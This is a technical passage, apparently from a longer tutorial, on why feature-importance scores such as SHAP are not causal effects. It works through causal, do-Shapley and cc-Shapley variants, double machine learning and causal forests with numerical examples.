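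A random forest trained on all the features had an error of 7.8% on ordinary batches and 8.7% under the intervention. Forests that followed the true causal graph had errors of 7.6% and 0.7%. They used only the direct causes of each variable and updated the other variables when batch size changed, while the first forest left staff numbers at their old values. The similar errors on ordinary batches did not show how much the two approaches would differ under the intervention.

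Zapata Gonzalez supplied the correct graph, which a real factory might not have, and did not test a wrong one. The advantage was also much smaller on four other simulated datasets. For XGBoost, the typical error under intervention was 104% with the graph and 112% without it.

### Features that are effects of the outcome

A feature that the outcome causes can be an excellent predictor, so its importance overstates its causal effect. In Vowels's simulation, for example, the feature H equals half the outcome plus a little noise, and it dominated the forest's importance ranking.

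H contained no more information about the outcome than the true causes did. Vowels's equations give the outcome a variance of about 7. Knowing H reduces the unexplained variance to about 0.04, and so does knowing the outcome's two direct causes, D and K. But a tree can get this information from H alone, whereas it would otherwise need both D and K. H therefore lowers the importance scores of the true causes, even though the model could predict about as well without it.

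Checking dates catches some features that are effects of the outcome. A dialysis record, for example, comes too late to be a fair input to a model that diagnoses kidney disease. Other cases are harder because an outcome can have effects before anyone records it. Cancer may cause weight loss months before it is diagnosed. That weight loss could help doctors find the cancer early, but regaining the weight would not treat it.

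### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known medical case, a model learned a real pattern that would have been dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

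The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose that with ordinary care 15% of patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of others, and that intensive care lowers the 15% to 5%. A model trained on these records would give patients with asthma a risk of 5%. If a hospital sent them home because of this prediction, they would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk to 5%.

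Intensive care is a mediator here, but unlike hypertension in the kidney example, it was not one of the model's features. The asthma association therefore included the benefit of the treatment. It might even have equaled the total effect of asthma under the hospitals' existing practice. But it would be wrong to conclude that patients with asthma need less care, because the care they need depends on their risk without the extra treatment.

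A neural network was the project's most accurate model, but the researchers considered it too risky to use on patients because it might have learned the asthma pattern along with others that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead because they could inspect it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model that was still readable, with a separate curve for each feature. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but doctors could see the problem in the curve and correct it.

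### How researchers word importance rankings

Importance rankings are common in applied research. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies and found that 61 used at least one method to explain their models, most often importance rankings and SHAP.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) used human readers and a language model to review 181 business papers that relied on SHAP or LIME. It found that researchers in 42.5% of the papers had treated explanations of a model as evidence about the outcome itself. Typical claims were that a positive SHAP value shows a helpful effect on the outcome, or that policymakers can use a feature ranking to decide how to improve it. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies more than half among the others. These figures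 include claims about associations as well as causes, so they do not show how many papers made explicitly causal claims.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SHAP and LIME can recover the true relationships. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each and computed the outcomes from the recorded features plus noise. They checked whether each explanation got the direction of the effects and the order of importance right. The explanations were often reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main reason for the errors. Since no hidden variable affected the outcome, this was an easier test than most real data would provide.

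Two medical reviews looked at the wider confusion between prediction and cause, mostly in studies that used regression instead of importance scores:

| | Ramspek and colleagues | Romo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed | 180 from six medical fields | 40 on drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Studies that mixed prediction and causation | 46 (26%) | 32 (80%) |
| Predictive studies that read predictors as causes | 14 of 47 (30%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

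The first review, *Prediction or causality* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021), covered highly ranked journals. One of its examples is a dementia risk score whose developers wrote that a high body mass index had some protective effect, which readers could take to mean that obesity is good for them. The second review, *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025), covered a much narrower set of studies and used somewhat different criteria, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. In 19 of its 30 predictive studies, the researchers recommended or proposed interventions to change the predictors.

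Romo and colleagues also mention that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people misread estimates from predictive studies as evidence that smoking protected against infection. The mistake contributed to unproductive research on nicotine and may have increased tobacco use.

*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, warns that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality does not show that improving it would change the chance of a birth. Other applied papers are inconsistent. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about patients with a brain haemorrhage, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", but the text below it says that SHAP does not infer causality.

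Sarpong and Commey list several misreadings from published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution, which is wrong even as a description of the model. Another is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more to the phenomenon under study.

### Do explanations change what people believe?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations change people's causal beliefs. They asked 93 people how a friend called Tom could raise his salary, and gave them nine factors to consider, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received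 a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, they were told that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with the factor tend to earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary. The first rating measures how strongly they believe the factor predicts salary, and the second how strongly they believe it affects salary. People who saw the explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups, but their ratings of how well the factors predict salary did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the AI's prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have made the factors look more causal without making them look more predictive.

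The result held in a second experiment with 271 people. Some of them also read that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations do not show what causes higher salaries. Among people who read this note, those who saw explanations gave recommendation ratings similar to those of people who saw only the prediction. The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, and both experiments used one familiar topic. Both also used counterfactual explanations, which are worded much like advice, so an importance ranking might have a weaker effect.

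Evidence from professionals is less direct. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency. Counsellors at six job centres saw a model's estimate of each client's risk of long-term unemployment. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the estimate, according to SHAP. The counsellors then made their own assessment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

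The researchers used the counsellors' assessments to infer which features, such as age or receiving a particular benefit, the counsellors regarded as strong causes. Counsellors who saw SHAP were relatively more confident when its explanation matched these beliefs. The confidence gap between cases with at least four matching features and cases with none was 0.28 points larger at the centres with SHAP than at the others. The figure was 0.03 when the comparison cases had up to two matching features. The experiment measured confidence instead of causal beliefs, and with only six centres, differences between them could have affected the result.

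In a similar field experiment, reported in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) found that counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation conflicted with their beliefs about one of its features. The researchers think such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones.

### Using a ranking to find errors and form hypotheses

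Importance rankings are still useful for finding mistakes in the data. If dialysis ranked first in a model meant to diagnose kidney disease, the analyst would know to check whether the hospital recorded it after the diagnosis. If so, the model has a data leak, which means a feature reveals the outcome through information that would not be available in real use. Removing the feature and retraining the model shows how accurate it is without the leak. But a feature with a low rank can also leak the outcome. If two columns both reveal it, each can have a refit importance near zero, because the retrained model can still use the other column.

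Rankings can also suggest hypotheses, and Carriero and colleagues accept this as a reason to explain a model. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (Komatsu, 2026) makes the fullest case for this use. In some areas of medicine, researchers have many measurements but little theory to tell them which ones matter. They also can't easily take tissue samples from organs such as the brain or the aorta. A ranking can then point to variables worth studying further, including some that matter only in combination, which testing one variable at a time would miss.

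Komatsu recommends comparing the rankings from several models and using the bootstrap (repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data) to see how much the scores vary. Researchers should then check the findings on independent data. Wang and colleagues' simulations give some support to comparing models. When equally accurate models had similar explanations, those explanations were usually closer to the true order of importance.

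These checks help rule out chance and the peculiarities of one model, but not confounding. Insulin would probably rank high in every good model of the kidney data, in every resample, and in data from a second hospital that did not record diabetes. A stable ranking is good evidence of a stable association, but that association could still have a noncausal explanation.

To turn a ranking into a causal hypothesis, researchers need to add knowledge about how the variables arise. For insulin, the work might go as follows:

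1. List the possible explanations. Insulin might damage the kidneys, diabetes might lead to both insulin and kidney disease, or kidney disease might change what doctors prescribe.
2. Find out what would distinguish them. Here the researchers would need each patient's diabetes status and the dates of the prescription and the first signs of kidney disease.
3. Compare patients who have equally severe diabetes but different treatments, using data that did not suggest the hypothesis in the first place.
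4. If an association remains, estimate the effect under explicit causal assumptions, or run a randomised trial if that is ethical.

The list of candidates should also include lower-ranked variables. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, point out that a highly ranked feature may only be a proxy for something nobody can change. A cause that people can change, however, may rank low because its effect passes through a mediator. A team that studied only the top feature in the kidney model would investigate insulin but not smoking.

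## Shapley values that use a causal graph

In the kidney disease example, insulin had the largest ordinary Shapley value, partly because the calculation used no information about how the variables affect one another. Several newer variants take a causal graph as an extra input. Most keep the Shapley formula, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features, and change only v(S), the value of knowing the features in a set S.

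*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose we know only that an employee has a master's degree. Marginal filling-in draws age and seniority from all employees, which ignores that a degree can lead to a more senior job. Conditional filling-in draws both from employees with a master's degree, as if getting a degree could change someone's age. A causal version uses do(Education = master's), so the degree affects seniority but not age.

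### Causal Shapley values: effects on the prediction

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a set as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This is the average prediction if someone set the features in S to the values they have in this case and the remaining features responded as the graph implies. Marginal filling-in intervenes only on the program's inputs, so the other features do not respond.

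In the earlier example, the model returns x₁, both features equal 1, their averages are 0 and their correlation is 0.9. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9, while setting it after x₁ adds nothing. Its causal Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.45. If x₂ does not cause x₁, setting x₂ never changes the expected prediction, so its value is 0.

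| How the features are related | Effect on the average prediction of raising x₂ by 1 | Causal Shapley value of x₂ | Asymmetric Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A third variable causes both | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Each contribution also has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when the feature is set to its value and the features not yet set keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of those features shifts in response. In the first row, x₂'s contribution is all indirect, and the other 0.55 is x₁'s direct contribution.

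The last column shows asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. These use conditional filling-in but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives x₂ its full effect of 0.9 in the first row. In the third row, neither feature causes the other, so the average includes both orders and x₂ gets the same misleading 0.45 as with ordinary conditional Shapley values.

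Adding an arrow that has no effect to the causal graph can also change asymmetric Shapley values a lot. In the example of two switches and one lamp, each switch gets a credit of ¼ when the lamp is on. Heskes and colleagues show that adding an arrow of strength zero from switch 1 to switch 2 changes the asymmetric credits to 0 and ½, while the causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

They also trained boosted trees to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 °C, which is cool for 10 October and warm for 3 December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal Shapley values credited mostly temperature on both days, so the two explanations were nearly the same. Asymmetric values credited mostly the season, which affects temperature. Causal Shapley values credited both season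 and temperature, and explained the two days differently.

The graph for this analysis was only a rough ordering, with the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. The method accepts groups ordered this way, but the analyst has to say whether the features in each group are correlated because they affect one another or because they share a common cause. *CAGE* (2024) extends the approach from single predictions to a model's overall accuracy, and also assumes that the analyst knows the causal structure.

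### Do-Shapley values: effects on the outcome

Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the prediction with the outcome:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

The difference matters most when a model uses effects of the outcome as inputs. If a model diagnoses kidney disease partly from dialysis records, changing a patient's record changes the prediction, so the record has a nonzero causal Shapley value. But changing the record does not change whether the patient has the disease, so its do-Shapley value is zero. Parafita and colleagues prove that the do-Shapley value is zero for every variable without a directed path to the outcome. This result depends on the graph the analyst drew, so a zero may be wrong if the graph is wrong.

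Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values agree if the model is accurate, none of its features is an effect of the outcome, and no unrecorded variable affects both the features and the outcome. Many prediction models do not meet these conditions, but *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as the same.

Even with a correct graph, a feature's do-Shapley value is its share of a combined effect, not the effect of changing that feature alone. In the first row of the table, x₂ affects the outcome only through x₁. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the average outcome by 0.9, but the do-Shapley value of x₂ is 0.45. Someone planning to intervene on x₂ alone would need the 0.9 figure.

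The values also add up to the difference between two averages, E[Y | do(X = x)] and E[Y], so they do not account for chance variation in a particular case. If a house sold for $20,000 more than the average for houses with its features, the explanation leaves out that $20,000. Parafita and colleagues show that one can attribute it to a separate noise term if the noise is additive and no unrecorded variable confounds the outcome with its causes.

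### Breakfast before a glucose test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example in which these methods give very different answers. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. The reading is

Glucose = 85 + 0.4 × Carbohydrates + 40 × Diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake that morning is independent of diabetes and averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes and carbohydrate intake both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

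The probability of diabetes given both measurements follows from these numbers:

P(Diabetes | Glucose, Carbohydrates) = σ(0.4 × (Glucose − 0.4 × Carbohydrates − 109.34))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The formula subtracts breakfast's contribution from the reading, and a higher remainder gives a higher probability of diabetes.

Suppose a patient has a carbohydrate intake of 100 at breakfast and a glucose reading of 150. The probability of diabetes is 15% when neither number is known, and it stays at 15% when only the carbohydrate intake is known. It is 92.2% given only the glucose reading but 56.6% given both, because the large breakfast accounts for part of the high reading. In the ordinary Shapley calculation, carbohydrates therefore contribute nothing if they are added first and −35.6 percentage points if they are added second, for an average of −17.8.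 Someone who read this average as a causal effect would conclude that a large breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes.

The ordinary contribution of feature j to a set S conditions on everything:

E[Y | X_j = x_j, X_S = x_S] − E[Y | X_S = x_S]

Martin and Haufe's causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, intervene on the features in S instead:

E[Y | X_j = x_j, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

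For carbohydrates, S is either empty or contains glucose. Observing a glucose of 150 makes breakfast informative about diabetes, since a small breakfast would explain less of the reading and make diabetes more likely. But under do(Glucose = 150), neither breakfast nor diabetes affects the reading. The probability of diabetes is 15% with or without information about breakfast, so the contribution is zero, and carbohydrates get a cc-Shapley value of zero.

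Glucose keeps its ordinary value. Nothing in the graph affects carbohydrate intake, so setting it to 100 has the same consequences as observing it, and cc-Shapley still uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. Applying each method's definition to this patient gives the following values, in percentage points:

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley, conditional | −17.8 | +59.4 |
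| Causal Shapley | −18.5 | +60.1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | +41.6 |
| Do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +59.4 |

Causal Shapley values still make carbohydrates look protective because they explain the model, which lowers its prediction when someone enters a larger breakfast. Do-Shapley values are zero for both features because neither one causes diabetes in this example.

The large cc-Shapley value for glucose is not a causal effect, because the method intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is scoring. High glucose is a sign of diabetes here, and lowering it would not remove the disease. Confounded features can get nonzero values for the same reason. When S is empty, the contribution is the plain association between the feature and the outcome, so bookshelves would still get some credit for predicting gum disease. The method reliably gives zero only to features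 that the graph separates entirely from the outcome, such as carbohydrates.

A drawback of intervening on some features and observing another is that the Shapley values no longer divide the prediction among the features. The cc-Shapley values in the table add up to 59.4, but the prediction is only 41.6 points above the baseline.

In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe made a high body mass index (BMI) a real cause of diabetes. BMI and diabetes both raised two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, because the calculation held the blood sugar measures fixed. The cc-Shapley values for a high BMI were positive, as expected.

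### Computing do-Shapley values

With d features there are 2ᵈ sets, and each needs its own causal effect. Jung and colleagues' approach derives a separate formula for each effect and trains models for the terms in it, which is impractical for a large graph. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model, consisting of the graph and a learned equation for each variable. To evaluate a set, they overwrite its variables with the chosen values, simulate the others and average the outcome. Even if the learned equations differ from the real mechanisms, the answer is right as long as the model reproduces the distribution of the data and the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the data determine it.

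They checked this on 30 simulated datasets with the correct graph. Flexible causal models came close to the true do-Shapley values, while linear ones did worse because they fitted the data poorly.

Many of the 2ᵈ interventions are also redundant. In the chain A → B → Y, setting both A and B has the same effect on Y as setting B alone, because A acts only through B. Parafita and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds such duplicates and reuses the stored result. In one case with 100 features and 1,000 random orders, it cut the calculation time from about 26 minutes to 21. In their tests on smaller graphs, the algorithm was about ten times as fast as evaluating every set.

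Witter and colleagues group sets of variables that must have the same value, so they can compute exact do-Shapley values with one evaluation per group. A chain of ten variables has 1,024 sets but only 11 groups, one for each variable that could be the last one fixed in the chain and one for fixing none. In graphs learned from 156 real datasets, the number of groups was often far below 2ᵈ, the number of sets for d variables. The researchers treated these learned graphs as the truth, so the experiments test the calculation's speed and precision, not whether the values describe real causes.

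They also prove that if the effects of all d single-variable interventions are identifiable, so are the effects of intervening on any larger set of variables. An analyst therefore needs to check identifiability only for those d interventions.

This grouping does not help if every feature affects the target directly. That is usually the case when the target is a forest's prediction, because the model takes each feature as an input.

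### Learned graphs and hidden causes

Most analysts do not have a reliable graph. Algorithms can learn one from data by testing which variables are independent, but several graphs often fit equally well. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes causal Shapley values for every graph in the learned set and reports the whole list. For two correlated features, the data cannot show which causes the other, so in the example with x₁ and x₂, the list for x₂ would contain both 0.45 and 0.

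On simulated and real data, the resulting explanations agreed better with the true causal effects than ordinary Shapley values did. Even when the algorithm learned the wrong set of graphs, the explanations were in most settings closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional Shapley values were. This suggests that a flawed graph can be better than none, but because the result is an average, any single explanation could still be less accurate than one made without a graph.

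The structure in the breakfast example is relatively easy to learn because carbohydrates and diabetes are independent until one takes glucose into account. Without hidden common causes, only a collider produces this pattern, so enough data would reveal the directions of the arrows. Martin and Haufe also tested learned graphs on 3,000 random linear systems with non-normal noise, which makes these directions easier to detect. Using the learned graphs removed nearly all of the collider bias, but real data may not be linear.

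Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the causal graph. They also acknowledge that it lacks the safeguards of some formula-based estimators, which can remain valid when one of their component models is wrong. Witter and colleagues leave the effect of graph errors to future work.

Hidden common causes are harder to deal with, and cc-Shapley assumes there are none. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises existing causal explanation methods for assuming that no unmeasured variable confounds the features and the model's predictions. This assumption fails when an explanation of an image classifier uses recognisable features of the image instead of the pixels the model receives.

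Do-Shapley values can be computed despite hidden common causes, as long as the effects remain identifiable. In the kidney data, suppose an analyst is unsure whether insulin harms the kidneys and draws an arrow from insulin to kidney disease. If the graph also shows diabetes as an unrecorded cause of both, the effect of insulin is not identifiable, and the software should not return a do-Shapley value. If the analyst leaves diabetes out of the graph, the software will return a number for insulin that includes the harm done by diabetes.

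### Explaining what happened to one person

A correct average effect can still be a poor explanation of one person's outcome. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) imagine that Alice gets a flu shot and catches flu anyway. In their example, the shot never causes flu, and 10% of people get the shot. Without it, 91% of people would catch flu, and with it, 1% would. Overall, 82% catch flu, so the do-Shapley value of Alice's shot is 1 − 82 = −81 percentage points.

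That figure fairly describes the vaccine, but it does not explain why Alice is ill, because the shot never causes flu and she would have been ill without it too. Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which consider only the possibilities consistent with what happened. These values compare the actual outcome with what would have happened to the same person if some of her features had taken values drawn from the population. The counterfactual Shapley value of Alice's shot is zero.

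They set three requirements for an explanation. A variable that could not have affected the outcome in this case should get no credit. A variable should get credit if any method that meets the first requirement could detect its influence. An unusual cause should get more credit than a common one, so that lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does. Counterfactual Shapley values meet all three, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. Ordinary, asymmetric and causal Shapley values fail the first.

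In one experiment, the researchers compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, one given colour images and the other greyscale. Ordinary Shapley values assigned hue the same credit in both, although the greyscale model could not use it. Interventional Shapley values correctly assigned hue no credit in the greyscale model. In the colour model, however, they credited hue even for images of the digit 0, which were white and had no hue to change. For those images, the range of possible counterfactual Shapley values for hue included zero.

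The experiment yielded ranges because counterfactual values depend on what would have happened to the same case under other conditions, which nobody observes. Lee and colleagues prove that for yes/no variables, observational data alone cannot narrow the range of these values, because for any such dataset, one causal model that fits it perfectly gives a feature the highest possible value and another gives it the lowest. In Alice's case, the zero depends on assuming that the shot never causes flu. Even a perfect trial that measured the rates of 91% and 1% could not confirm this, because the 1% who fell ill after the shot might have stayed well without it.

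## Estimating causal effects with forests and other learners

Flexible models such as random forests can help estimate causal effects, but only as part of a different procedure. The analyst chooses a single feature as the treatment and asks how the outcome would change if someone changed that feature, instead of training one model and scoring all of its features. The analyst then argues that the available data can answer this question, and only afterwards uses forests or other learners to adjust for the confounders. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, stress that no estimation method can replace the argument that the data can answer the question.

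### Three assumptions

For a yes/no treatment D, let Y(1) be the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. The average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | do(D = 1)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)]

If W stands for the recorded confounders, the usual argument for identification needs three assumptions:

- No unmeasured confounding: (Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ D | W. Among people with the same W, those who get the treatment would not have done better or worse than the others anyway. This holds if W meets the back-door criterion.
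- Overlap: 0 < P(D = 1 | W = w) < 1 for every w. As with partial dependence, the data need both treated and untreated people of every kind.
- Consistency: the recorded outcome is Y(1) for a treated person and Y(0) for an untreated one. This can fail if "treatment" covers several different things, or if one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

Analysts can partly check overlap by looking for people whose predicted probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1. Judging the other two assumptions mostly requires knowing how the data arose. In scikit-learn's wage simulation, for example, leaving out ability violates the first assumption, so the methods below would overestimate the effect of a degree on wages, as the ordinary regression did.

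### Regressing residuals on residuals

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed the best-known way of combining machine learning with this kind of adjustment. Its standard example assumes that the treatment has the same effect θ on everyone, while the confounders can act in any way:

Y = θD + g(W) + U

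D = m(W) + V

Here U and V are the parts of the outcome and the treatment that the other terms do not explain. The procedure, double machine learning, has four steps:

1. Divide the cases into folds, for instance five.
2. For each fold, train two models on the other four folds. One predicts the outcome from W, and the other predicts the treatment from W.
3. Predict the outcome and the treatment for each case in the held-out fold, and subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves an outcome residual Ỹ and a treatment residual D̃.
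4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals across all the cases.

The slope is the estimated effect:

θ̂ = Σᵢ D̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σᵢ D̃ᵢ²

The two models can be random forests, neural networks or anything else that predicts well.

A small example shows what the residuals accomplish. Suppose there is one confounder Z, and

D = Z + V

Y = D + 2Z

Z and V are independent and both have variance 1. The true effect of D is 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3Z + V, so the covariance of D and Y is 3 + 1 = 4. The variance of D is 2, so a plain regression of Y on D has a slope of 4/2 = 2, twice the true effect.

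The best prediction of D from Z is Z, which leaves a residual of V. The best prediction of Y from Z is 3Z, which also leaves V. Regressing Y's residual on D's residual therefore gives a slope of 1. V is the part of the treatment unrelated to the confounder, so comparing people with different values of V is like comparing people whose treatment was assigned at random.

### Why one predictive model is not enough

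Training a single model to predict Y from D and Z, then checking how its prediction changes with D, can give the wrong effect even when the model predicts Y well. In the example, a model might learn 1.2D + 1.6Z instead of D + 2Z. It would account for 99.2% of the variance of Y, but its effect for D would be 20% too high. Because D and Z are correlated, moving some of the weight from one to the other barely changes the predictions.

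Errors like this are normal in machine learning, because most methods deliberately flatten their predictions somewhat to make them less sensitive to noise. Ahrens and colleagues call the resulting error in the estimated effect "regularization bias". In a simulation, Chernozhukov and colleagues used a random forest to learn g. They computed the plug-in estimate by subtracting the forest's predictions from the outcome and regressing the remainder on the treatment. The estimates were badly biased, even though g was a smooth function of a few variables and should have suited a forest. Double machine learning, also with forests, gave approximately unbiased estimates on the same data.

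The example with Z shows why. Suppose that every model shrinks its predictions towards the average by the same percentage:

| Shrinkage | Plug-in estimate | Residual-on-residual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The plug-in estimate's error is proportional to the shrinkage. The residual method's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so halving the shrinkage in both models cuts it to about a quarter. This insensitivity to small errors is called Neyman orthogonality.

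The held-out folds deal with a second problem, overfitting. Suppose the treatment model is perfect, but the outcome model was trained on the same cases it predicts and has fitted half of each case's V. The outcome residuals are then V/2 instead of V, which halves the estimated effect to 0.5. Predicting only held-out cases prevents this, because the model wasn't trained on their outcomes. Holding out each fold in turn (cross-fitting) lets every case contribute to the estimate.

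The theory still requires reasonably good predictions. According to Ahrens and colleagues, a common benchmark is that each model's typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of cases n grows. Forests with default settings are not guaranteed to meet this benchmark, and no known method meets it when W has many dimensions and the relationship has no simplifying structure.

Estimates of a causal effect can depend on the choice of learner. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of how the reward for a task on MTurk, an online job platform, affects the time the task takes to fill. The confounders included the text of the task descriptions. Reasonable learners gave estimates that differed enough to change the economic conclusion. The random division into folds also adds some variation, which analysts can gauge by repeating the procedure with new folds.

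### When the effect varies from person to person

For a yes/no treatment, double machine learning does not have to assume that everyone has the same effect. Let ℓ(d, w) be the predicted outcome for someone with treatment d and confounders w, and let r(w) be the predicted probability of treatment. The estimate of the average effect is the average over all cases of

ℓ(1, W) − ℓ(0, W) + D(Y − ℓ(1, W)) / r(W) − (1 − D)(Y − ℓ(0, W)) / (1 − r(W))

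The first two terms alone would give the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot for D. The other two correct that difference using the model's errors on real cases.

Suppose that 20 of 100 older patients received a drug, as the treatment model predicts (r = 0.2), and that the outcome model's predictions for older patients on the drug are 2 points too low. The errors of the 20 treated patients then average 2. Dividing by 0.2 raises the average to 10, for a total of 200. Spread over all 100 patients, this adds the missing 2 points to the estimate. The result is correct in large samples if either model is right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. Overlap matters because if only one older patient in 100 received the drug, that person's error would be multiplied by 100.

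### Causal forests

An average effect may be of little use to a doctor who has to decide about one patient. Causal forests estimate how the effect of a treatment varies with people's features. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, keep most of Breiman's algorithm but change what the trees look for. They choose the cut that maximises

(n₁n₂ / n²) × (effect in part 1 − effect in part 2)²

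where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two parts and n is their total. With average outcomes in place of effects, this would be the fall in variance that an ordinary regression tree maximises. *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests* (2023) points out that the algorithm can't observe any individual's effect, so it has to estimate effects from groups of treated and untreated people.

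In a hypothetical drug trial, half the patients smoke and half are over 60. Non-smokers score 30 points higher than smokers on a recovery scale, but the drug adds 4 points in both groups. Older and younger patients have the same average score, but the drug adds 6 points for the older ones and 2 for the younger. An ordinary forest would split on smoking, which reduces the variance in scores by ¼ × 30² = 225, and not on age, which doesn't reduce it. A causal forest would split on age, because that reduces the variance in the drug's effect by ¼ × 4² = 4, while splitting on smoking reduces it by 0.

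To estimate the effect for a new patient, the forest gives each training case i a weight αᵢ based on shared cells, as an ordinary forest does. The estimate is then essentially the residual-on-residual slope from double machine learning, with these weights:

Effect = Σᵢ αᵢD̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢD̃ᵢ²

Each tree chooses its cuts using one part of its data and estimates effects using another, so chance differences that influence the cuts do not exaggerate the estimates.

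The residuals come from ordinary forests that predict the outcome and the treatment. Without the residuals, confounding could distort the early splits, where the groups are still very mixed. The R package grf, the standard software, computes the residuals from out-of-bag predictions. Simulations in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) suggest this can leave some bias, which cross-fitting with separate folds removed.

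### What importance means in a causal forest

Causal forests also come with importance scores, which readers may misinterpret because of the word "causal". A high score means that the treatment's effect varies with the feature, not that the feature causes the outcome. In the recovery example, smoking could be the strongest cause of poor recovery and still have an ideal importance of zero. The scores also depend on the treatment and outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment whose effect on survival may vary with smoking, while its effect on the length of a hospital stay may vary with the hospital's size and location.

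The score in the grf package counts how often the trees split on each feature, with no fixed scale. Bénard and Josse (2025), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, propose a causal version of refit importance. If τ is the treatment effect as a function of a person's features, the importance of feature Xⱼ is

(Var[τ] − Var[E(τ | all features except Xⱼ)]) / Var[τ]

This is the share of the variation in the effect that is lost when Xⱼ is unavailable. It is zero for features that do not modify the effect.

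Estimating it by retraining without Xⱼ is harder than for an ordinary forest, because Xⱼ may be a confounder and omitting it would reintroduce confounding. Bénard and Josse therefore compute the residuals with all the features and drop Xⱼ only from the causal forest. They prove that this is enough if Xⱼ does not modify the effect. If Xⱼ is both a confounder and a modifier, they add a correction. The correction was negligible in most of their experiments, but in one designed to need it, a score that should have been 1 was 1.57 without the correction and 0.98 with it. They also subtract the change from retraining with a different random seed.

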